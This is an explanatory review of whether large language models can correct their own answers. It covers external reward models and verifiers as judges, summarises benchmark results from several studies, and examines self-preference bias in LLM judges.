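# External reward models as judges of a language model's self-correction, and whether they avoid self-preference bias

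## The correction loop and what makes its judge external

Self-correction is a way to improve a large language model's answers without retraining it. The model drafts an answer, something judges the draft, and the model writes a new version based on that judgement. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, define self-correction as refining a model's responses with language models at the time of use, possibly with outside tools or knowledge.

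In the simplest arrangement, called intrinsic self-correction, the model that wrote the draft also judges and revises it, with no outside information about whether the answer is right. This requires only extra prompts, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that it failed on reasoning problems with the models of the time. The usual remedy is an external evaluator, which is anything other than the generating model that judges its answers, such as a person, a program or another language model. It can also be a reward model, which is trained, usually on pairs of answers with the better one labelled, to give an answer a score meant to reflect its quality. Since about 2022 developers have used these scores to train chat assistants, so a reward model is often already available.

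A reward model is appealing as a judge because it did not write the answer, so a bias towards its own writing should not affect its scores. How far that holds depends on what the judge does in the loop and where it came from.

### One loop, five decisions

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Draft: the generating model writes an answer.
2. Judge: the judge examines the draft. If it finds no fault, the procedure ends here.
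3. Revise: the generator writes a new version, with the judge's feedback in its prompt.
4. Judge again: the judge examines the new version.
5. Keep or discard: the version with the better judgement survives.
6. Stop, or return to step 3 with the surviving version.

Published systems often leave steps out. In the best-known early version, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, one model drafts, comments and revises under three different prompts, and the basic algorithm returns whichever version came last. Nothing in it compares the new version with the old, so a revision that spoils a good draft goes out as the answer. (For tasks with several competing criteria they did have the model produce numerical scores, to help choose among versions.)

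*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) describes a correction system as three functions. A language model maps a task to an output, a critic maps the task and output to feedback, and a refiner maps the task, output and feedback to a new output. "Feedback" here covers five different decisions, which different components can make.

One decision is whether to revise at all. When answers are simply right or wrong, another attempt can improve only a wrong answer and risks spoiling a right one. Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, used a separate model, the Asker, to make this decision. They fine-tuned (trained further) versions of Meta's LLaMA model to produce the sub-questions that a sound solution must answer, check the draft against them, and then decide whether to refine it.

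Locating the error matters most in long solutions. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, divide refinement into deciding when, where and how to refine a solution, and train a reward model to find the first bad step. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) also uses a judge that checks each step to find the faulty ones, whereas earlier methods with external feedback checked only whether the answer was correct.

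A model can know where a problem is and still not know what to change. Madaan and colleagues prompt for feedback that is "actionable" and "specific". In their example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the useful feedback identifies the loop as slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2. Feedback such as "Make it faster" would be less useful.

The loop also needs a way to choose which version to keep. In Shridhar and colleagues' system, a second trained model, the Truster, ranks the draft against the revision and can restore the draft. Havrilla and colleagues choose among three candidates: the draft, a "global" revision written from the draft alone, and a "local" revision written from the draft and the position of its first error.

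The remaining decision is when to stop. Madaan and colleagues allow at most four rounds, or let the model signal that it has finished. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, put a calculation in place of such rules of thumb. If the current version has score x and is worth g(x), and another round costs c, the loop should stop when

g(x) ≥ −c + E[V(x′)],

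where x′ is the score after the next round and E[V(x′)] is the expected value of carrying on from there in the best way. Suppose one round remains, a score of 0.80 is worth 80 cents, and a round costs 5 cents. If the better of the old and new versions will score 0.83 on average, the round buys 3 cents of quality for 5, and the loop should end.

In the coding set-up that Hammar and colleagues use, a test suite scores each version and the system keeps the highest-scoring version so far, so the score never falls. This guarantee applies only to the score, so if a fallible judge did the scoring instead, the system could keep a version that is worse than the one it replaced.

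### The kinds of judge

Suppose a language model is asked the price of twelve pens, which are sold in packs of three at £2 a pack. Its draft has two steps: "Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs at £2 cost £6." The first step is right and the second is wrong. The outputs below are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

| Judge | What it is | Output on this draft |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The generator, prompted to check its own work | "The calculation looks correct." |
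| LLM judge | A general language model prompted to score or compare answers | 3 out of 10 |
| Critic | A model that judges in words | "Step 2 is wrong: 4 × 2 is 8." |
| Reward model | A model trained to score whole answers | −1.4 |
| Process reward model | A reward model that scores each step | 0.97, then 0.06 |
| Verifier | A program or check that works by rule | Fail: the answer key has £8 |

Researchers use these names loosely. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) count LLM judges among the "generative" reward models, which write text from which a program extracts the score. "Discriminative" reward models output only a number. They also note that people often call reward models verifiers. This can cause confusion, because a trained reward model only estimates a score, whereas passing a unit test shows that the program works on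 the cases the test covers.

The form of a judge's output limits which decisions it can take over from the generator. A single score can settle whether to revise, which version to keep and when to stop, but it doesn't show where the error is or how to fix it. Pan and colleagues observe that scalar feedback is easy to build into a system but less descriptive than feedback in words. A process reward model also shows where the error is, and a critic can suggest a fix. With an ordinary reward model as the judge, the generator must still work out where it went wrong and what to do about it, which is much of what it had to do without a judge.

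### How preferences become a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, known as the base model. They replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. They then need pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

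The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual form by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

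P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that A wins is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator preferred. The loss on this pair is about 0.20 if the annotator preferred A and about 1.70 if the annotator preferred B. In the second case, training changes the weights (the numbers inside the network) much more.

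The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. And because both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt, the rule doesn't ensure that a score of 2.0 means the same thing for different prompts. This isn't a problem when choosing between a draft and its revision. But deciding whether a single draft needs revision requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits one prompt may be wrong for another.

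Outcome reward models avoid this difficulty because developers train them on answers labeled right or wrong, so their output can be read directly as the probability that the answer is correct. Process reward models are trained on a label for every step. Liu and colleagues point out that this label can mean either that the step is correct or that it is likely to lead to a correct final answer. A correct step in a solution that is unlikely to reach the right answer would get a positive label only under the first meaning.

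"Preferences" can also reflect correctness rather than taste. Shridhar and colleagues train their Truster with the pairwise loss above, using a correct solution as the preferred answer in each pair and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

### Four degrees of externality

An external judge can be separate from the writer in its weights, its base model, its training data or the information it is given. It may be separate in some of these ways but not others.

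Having separate weights is the least demanding way for a judge to be external. A copy of the generator with a new output layer, trained on preferences, is a distinct model with its own parameters, but it still shares with the generator everything it learned before that training. If the generator also wrote the answers in the training pairs and was prompted to label them, the judge is external only in having separate weights.

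A judge is more external when its base model comes from a different family than the model whose answers it judges, because a reward model can inherit preferences from its base model. A model family is a group of models that share a developer's pretraining line. Shridhar and colleagues built their Truster on LLaMA 13B and used it on answers from LLaMA 70B and from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Truster was therefore more external to the OpenAI models than to LLaMA 70B, which belongs to its own family.

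Training data can tie a judge to a generator even when their base models differ. Liu and colleagues list a reward model called PairJudge RM, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. If a Gemini model writes the answers, the judge has a different base model but learned from labels produced by the generator's own model family. Such a tie doesn't necessarily make the judge favour the generator. Havrilla and colleagues train their outcome reward model on samples from the model it will judge, so its score partway through a solution estimates that model's chance of finishing correctly. If the model nearly always fails at division, a division problem gets a low score before the first step, however good the solution that follows.

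Whether a judge has new information is a separate question from whether it is a different model. A model that reads the error message from running its own program judges with its own weights, but it has evidence it lacked when it wrote the code. Kamoi and colleagues include this distinction in their classification, where intrinsic self-correction uses the same model and the same information for the draft and the correction. They also add a fairness condition. If a web search helps the correction and could equally have helped the draft, withholding it from the draft makes correction look better than it is.

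A reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer, both of which the generator already had, so it can add only what it learned about answers in general from its training labels. Some designs also include a reference answer in its input, which makes its score oracle feedback, meaning feedback from a source with access to the correct answer. Anyone who already has the correct answer has little need for a corrected one, and Kamoi and colleagues class correction with ground-truth answers as unrealistic.

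### Two questions, and two quantities to keep apart

Whether an external judge removes a model's preference for its own text is a separate question from whether it improves the corrections. Choosing by coin toss would be unbiased but useless. A judge with a marked bias may still catch enough errors to be worth using.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference, sometimes called self-enhancement bias, as the tendency of an LLM judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models. But a strong model's answers may really be the best available, in which case the judge is right to rank them first. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore separates illegitimate self-preference from justified choices. In the strict sense, a judge shows self-preference when it favours a text more than the quality warrants because it wrote that text.

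Score inflation is the amount by which a judge's score exceeds the measured quality of an answer, whatever the cause. A judge may, for example, rate every model's answers generously or mistake length for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for true quality, so that high scores for good answers are not counted as bias. When the judge rates answers one at a time, the gap between the two measures inflation, and showing self-preference also requires a comparison with how it rates other models' answers. Suppose a judge rates its own answers at 8 on average when their measured quality is 6, an inflation of 2 points. If it also overrates equally good answers from other models by 2 points, it is merely lenient. If it overrates those by only half a point, the remaining 1.5 points may be self-preference, provided nothing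 else about the answers explains them.

A reward model that outputs only a number writes no answers, so it has no text of its own to favour and cannot show self-preference in the strict sense. It can still inflate one generator's scores more than another's, which affects the correction loop in much the same way.

The harm from this bias depends on the decision the judge is making. The draft and the revision usually come from the same generator. If the judge adds 1.5 points to everything that generator writes, the gap between the two scores doesn't change, so the judge still picks the same version. But the same 1.5 points can lift a faulty draft above the cutoff for revision, so it is never revised. The bonus may also differ between the two versions. A revision that takes its wording from another model's critique could lose part of the bonus, and the judge would then tend to reject the better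 answer.

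## Correction without outside feedback

Early evidence for intrinsic self-correction looked good. Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single answer. When GPT-4 revised its own dialogue replies, the revised reply won 74.6% of comparisons with the original. On a task that requires a text to include up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%.

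Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain on grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. The trouble was in the judging step, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although it had got about a quarter of them wrong. Even if its answers to the other 6% were all wrong, it had approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source pointed out which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

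### The 2023 test

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested self-correction on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported large gains from it. It used 1,319 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which required the model to recall and combine several facts from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and listed any problems, then answered again with that review in its prompt. It could review and revise its answer up to twice. The paper tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets and the other models on random samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA).

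The last column below comes from a separate run in which the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. All figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
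| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

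Without the answer key, no model improved on its starting score on any benchmark, but the size of the losses varied widely. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a loss of three questions out of 200, and lost only one with a milder review prompt. For the strongest models of the time, the result is closer to no gain than to harm. Llama 2, by contrast, lost more than a third of its correct answers on both benchmarks.

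GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Accuracy fell most on CommonSenseQA, because its wrong options tend to look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later measured this kind of damage in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and then revise its answers. Revision changed the answer from right to wrong on 15.8% of all problems and from wrong to right on 4.6%, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model made 30% of its correct answers wrong and corrected about 10% of its incorrect ones. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter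 of the first answers were right. The prompt may have contributed, since the version in their examples opens with "There might be an error in the solution above".

### What the answer key contributed

The contrast with the last column comes from simple bookkeeping. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and w the chance that it repairs a wrong one. After one round of intrinsic self-correction the accuracy is

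a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

If the loop stops whenever the answer matches the answer key, no right answer gets changed, so r is zero. The final accuracy is then a + (1 − a)w, which can't be lower than the initial accuracy a. Any procedure that sometimes reaches the right answer, even by chance, will therefore look like successful correction.

On multiple-choice questions, blind guessing can raise accuracy if an answer key shows which answers are wrong. GPT-3.5 starts at 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. Replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the options not yet tried would raise accuracy to about 82% after one round and 88% after two. GPT-3.5 with the key reached 89.7%, so its reviews may have added almost nothing. Guessing won't solve a GSM8K problem, so the 8.4-point gain there does mean that GPT-3.5 reached right answers on later attempts. But it ran with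 random sampling on, so it could have reached some of them by trying again without any review.

The study found two more ways in which earlier comparisons overstated the benefit of self-correction, one of which was a poor first prompt. In the concept-inclusion task from Self-Refine, the original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, but the feedback step did. When the first prompt included this instruction explicitly, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without self-correction, compared with 67.0% in the published self-corrected results. Applying the correction steps to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

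The other was an unequal number of model calls. A correction loop calls the model several times, so it should be compared with another method that uses the same number of calls. In a "debate" on GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised one another's answers over two rounds, producing nine responses and reaching 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A correction loop with an external reward model also has to beat majority voting with the same number of calls.

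### When correction works

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work published up to May 2024 to see how common these faults were. RCI and Reflexion relied on the correct answers in some of their experiments. A detoxification study did not ask for harmless text in its first prompt, which left the correction step an easy improvement to make. Self-Refine generated some of its first drafts from prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Excluding such cases, the survey found no major study in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks.

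It did find three conditions under which correction works. The first is that checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can verify each name with a separate question, which Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does with some success. The second is reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter. The third is fine-tuning on a large amount of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

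Much of the early optimism came from the idea that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that this held only for tasks where verification is unusually easy, and that the bottleneck is producing feedback, since models can revise well once the feedback is reliable. In later experiments, however, models sometimes failed to use correct feedback. Kamoi and colleagues also point out that most studies with negative results had used simple review prompts, so better prompts might have improved the results.

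### A sound check in place of the model's own

If self-correction fails because of poor judging, replacing only the judge should make it work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 on four kinds of problem for which a program can check proposed solutions. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the meaningful words disguised.

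GPT-4 proposed a solution, which a judge accepted or criticised. After a criticism, GPT-4 tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The judge was either GPT-4 itself or the checking program, which is a sound verifier, meaning its verdicts are always right. In another variant, GPT-4 answered the same prompt 15 times without history or feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 of each kind.

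| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Program reports only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-judging lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while the program raised it on all four. GPT-4's main error as a judge was rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop continued after a correct answer had been found. It rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans on ordinary Blocksworld, where self-judging improved the score.

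Self-correction on Game of 24 failed in a different way. GPT-4's verdicts were right 87% of the time, but only about 5 in 100 first drafts are correct. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. If those rates carry over to first drafts, it would accept about 4 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones out of every 100, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any fallible judge, including a reward model, when the generator rarely succeeds.

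Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism mattered little. Their results support this on three of the four problems, but not on Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 reached 87% when the verifier named the first error, compared with 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong. Even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. So a judge that gives only a score can provide much of the benefit of outside feedback, though on some tasks it will fail to provide a good part of it.

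### Tools do not guarantee a gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares correction methods on a single benchmark, CorrectBench. The comparison used about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and a range of open and proprietary models. The table below gives the models' average accuracy with a plain prompt, then the change in points under each method. Chain of thought is a single answer written step by step, with no correction. RCI, CoVe and Self-Refine are intrinsic methods. Reflexion appears in versions without and with outside tools, and the last three methods also use outside resources such as web search.

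| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80.8 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Chain of thought | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −12.6 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 | – |
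| Reflexion, no tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 | – |
| Reflexion, tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.0 | +6.2 | – |
| RARR | +4.7 | +0.6 | +18.3 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 |
| RATT | −1.2 | +0.9 | +7.3 | +1.6 | +6.8 | +5.6 | +0.7 |
| CRITIC | – | +1.8 | – | −9.0 | – | – | – |

Several of these figures seem to contradict the 2023 result, since CoVe and Self-Refine improve on the plain prompt almost everywhere. But on GSM8K, chain of thought alone gains as much as either of them, so the correction may have contributed nothing beyond a more careful answer. The huge gains on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, start from a suspiciously low base, given that guessing among the usual four options would score 25%. The gains on AQUA and MATH, two other maths sets, are harder to explain away, because both intrinsic methods helped there and chain of thought did not.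 However, the samples are small, and the baselines use only a single answer, so it is unclear whether using the extra calls for a majority vote would have helped as much.

Outside help did not always raise accuracy either. CRITIC, which has the model check its work with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points on average, and RATT lowered it slightly on HotpotQA. Reflexion did far better with tools than without them. Tie and colleagues attribute this to its design, which assumes that tools are available, and add that weaker models without tools got stuck repeating wrong answers.

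The effect of self-correction depends on the model as well as the method. With the intrinsic methods, Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell sharply on AQUA and on HumanEval, a coding dataset. DeepSeek-V3 stayed near its baseline, with slight gains on CommonSenseQA, GPQA and MATH and slight losses elsewhere. Tie and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, meaning one trained further for long, multi-step problems, because it learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that an added correction step helps it little because it already checks its own work. They found that reasoning models generally improved little despite the extra time, although QwQ, a smaller one, improved on most of the datasets.

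### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model then answers. The question and the wording of the error are identical in both conditions.

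The gap between the two is what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer on 90.6% of very easy questions when the user made the error, and on 46.2% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and three datasets, which ranged from trivial sums to real multi-step maths mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

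Self-preference is one of the usual explanations for failed self-correction, but the models had not written these errors, which came from simple rules, GPT-4.1, and other models' solutions. The text was also the same in both conditions, so a liking for its style can't account for the gap. Only its place in the conversation differed, and Tsui limits the claim to that.

Training data is a more likely cause of the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in fine-tuning datasets. The typical example in ordinary datasets had none, while in two large datasets written by reasoning models it had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With this addition, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off went from 11.7% correct to 86.8%, slightly above its score with the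 mode on. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

These figures don't measure self-correction in general, because the test doesn't prompt the model to check anything, as the 2023 experiments explicitly did, and because planted errors differ from the errors a model makes. When Tsui put models' real mistakes in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That range is only a lower bound on how often they had the knowledge to do better, but it is low. Handing an answer to a fresh copy of the same model may therefore add little when the mistakes are real, and a useful outside judge probably needs knowledge that the first model lacks.

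### Training correction in

Another remedy is to train the model to revise well, but Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on its own successful revisions barely works. After training on these alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash's second answers on MATH scored 14.2 points lower than its first, a larger drop than before training. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right turned the drop into a gain of 0.4 points. Training on artificial pairs of a wrong answer and a right one gave a gain of 1.8 points.

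They identify two causes. First, the recorded mistakes come from the model before training, so the trained model learns to fix errors it no longer makes. Second, a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then changing almost nothing.

SCoRe trains a model to correct itself through reinforcement learning. The model makes two attempts at a problem, an answer checker scores them, and training reinforces the responses that score well. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first close to what the original model would write. This prevents it from improving only the first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. After training, the model works without the checker and has to decide by itself whether anything is wrong.

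Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points over the untrained model. Revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4. The 4.4-point gain is modest, but it is a real case of intrinsic self-correction on a reasoning task. The researchers also report that, with a fixed number of samples, using some for revision worked better than using all of them for independent answers.

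SCoRe still relies on outside information, but it does so during training, when an answer checker identifies the correct attempts. Training stores those judgements in the weights of the model that writes the answers, whereas a reward model stores them in a separate judge.

Reasoning models take this further by correcting themselves within a single long answer. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they corrected errors slightly better in their own reply than in the user's. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, trained this ability directly. They took failed solutions by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cut each one off halfway, and had the model finish it several times. They then trained the model on the completions that reached the right answer, leaving the original first half out of the training signal so the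 model would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. The same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 34.7%, so most of the gain came from the extra training itself. The remaining 2.8 points equal less than one of the competition's 30 problems, although a 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar advantage of 2 points. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single answer, so their result concerns how the model recovers from errors while writing and doesn't show that it can review a finished answer. Some of the cut-off halves may also have contained no error yet. The method needs no critic or reward model, but it used an answer key to select the training examples.

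### Which part of the 2023 claim survives

Asking a model to review its finished reasoning is still not a reliable way to make its answer more accurate if the model has had no training in correction and gets no new information. The best evidence against this is the gains on AQUA and MATH in CorrectBench, but those tests need to be repeated with larger samples and the same number of calls for the baseline. The 2023 criticism of using answer keys also still holds, because it depends on arithmetic and not on any particular model.

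The broad claim that language models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback no longer holds. SCoRe is a counterexample, and reasoning models recover from many errors before they finish an answer. If Tsui's counts are representative, the models tested in 2023 had seen little correction in training.

This changes what an external judge is for. With GPT-3.5, a judge could be useful just by stopping the model from making good answers worse. A reasoning model has already removed the errors it can find, so the judge must catch the ones the model missed, which are likely to be harder to find.

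## How far language models prefer their own text

Language models often choose their own text over text from other sources, which is one of the main arguments for using a separate reward model as the judge. Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias, and recent estimates are far lower than early ones.

### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then gave each model unlabelled pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it preferred and which it had written. Because models often favour an option for its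 position, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was 70.5% on XSUM and 91.2% on CNN/DailyMail, where 50% means no preference. Its scores for recognizing its own summaries were 67.2% and 74.7%. The weaker models showed much less self-preference and self-recognition. GPT-3.5 preferred its own summaries on XSUM (58.2%) but not on CNN/DailyMail (43.1%), and Llama 2's preference was within about a percentage point of 50% on both. Panickssery and colleagues also mention an earlier question-answering study in which GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5.

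To test whether recognizing their own text causes models to prefer it, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. If so, better recognition should strengthen the preference. They also trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows GPT-3.5's average confidence, in percent, in its own summary on CNN/DailyMail.

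| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| Its own summary | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| The more readable summary | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| The longer summary | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| The summary with more vowels | 17.6 | 17.1 |

Preference rises and falls with recognition, even in the copies that learned nothing about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues take the relationship as evidence that recognition causes preference. However, the copy trained on length gave almost the same answer to the recognition and preference questions, probably because it picked the longer summary each time. Fine-tuning may have taught each copy a single way of choosing between two summaries, which it then applied to any question that called for a "1" or a "2". In that case, the correlation shows that the two questions get the same answer, but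 it is little evidence of why a model prefers its own text.

The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that training improved the summaries themselves. On average, the models chose the new summaries over the originals only 46% of the time. The researchers also found a moderate correlation between recognition and preference in GPT-3.5 before any fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't fully establish the cause.

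They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so some of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries may have been justified. Their indirect evidence of bias is that the rates at which two models prefer their own summaries add up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own in 60% of the same pairs, then both models choose their own in at least 30% of pairs, and they can't both be right. Some of the preference must therefore be unjustified, but these rates don't show which model is wrong.

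### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest a different explanation, that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and perplexity measures how improbable the words are overall. If every word has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if every word has a probability of 1/10, it is 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for low perplexity would look like self-preference.

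The researchers tested the idea on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' replies. For each pair, they calculated how much more predictable one reply was to the judge and compared the judge's choice with the human one. Four of the six judges favoured predictable replies more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own reply, so at a given level of predictability, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply.

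The six judges were small open models from 2023. Llama 2 and later Llama models also leaned towards predictable replies, but the data contained none of their own replies, so their self-preference couldn't be measured. GPT-4 had the strongest apparent self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity values, so the explanation remains untested on that model.

If self-preference bias depends on a model recognising its own work, a separate judge should be free of it, but if it depends on predictability, the judge should also favour text from similar models, which will be predictable to it too. Wataoka and colleagues did not test this. A reward model could have the same bias if, after preference training, it still favours text that is predictable to its base model. Using a different model as the judge would then not be enough to avoid the bias if both models learned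 from similar text.

### When the model's own answer is better

A strong model may deserve to win most comparisons. In 2,238 Chatbot Arena pairs that included a GPT-4 reply, people preferred that reply 1,960 times (87.6%). GPT-4 chose its own reply 2,012 times (89.9%), only 2.3 percentage points more often.

Yet Wataoka and colleagues report a bias of 0.520 for GPT-4 from the same counts, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. The score is the difference between two rates of agreement with people. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.49%). When people preferred the other reply, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.45%).

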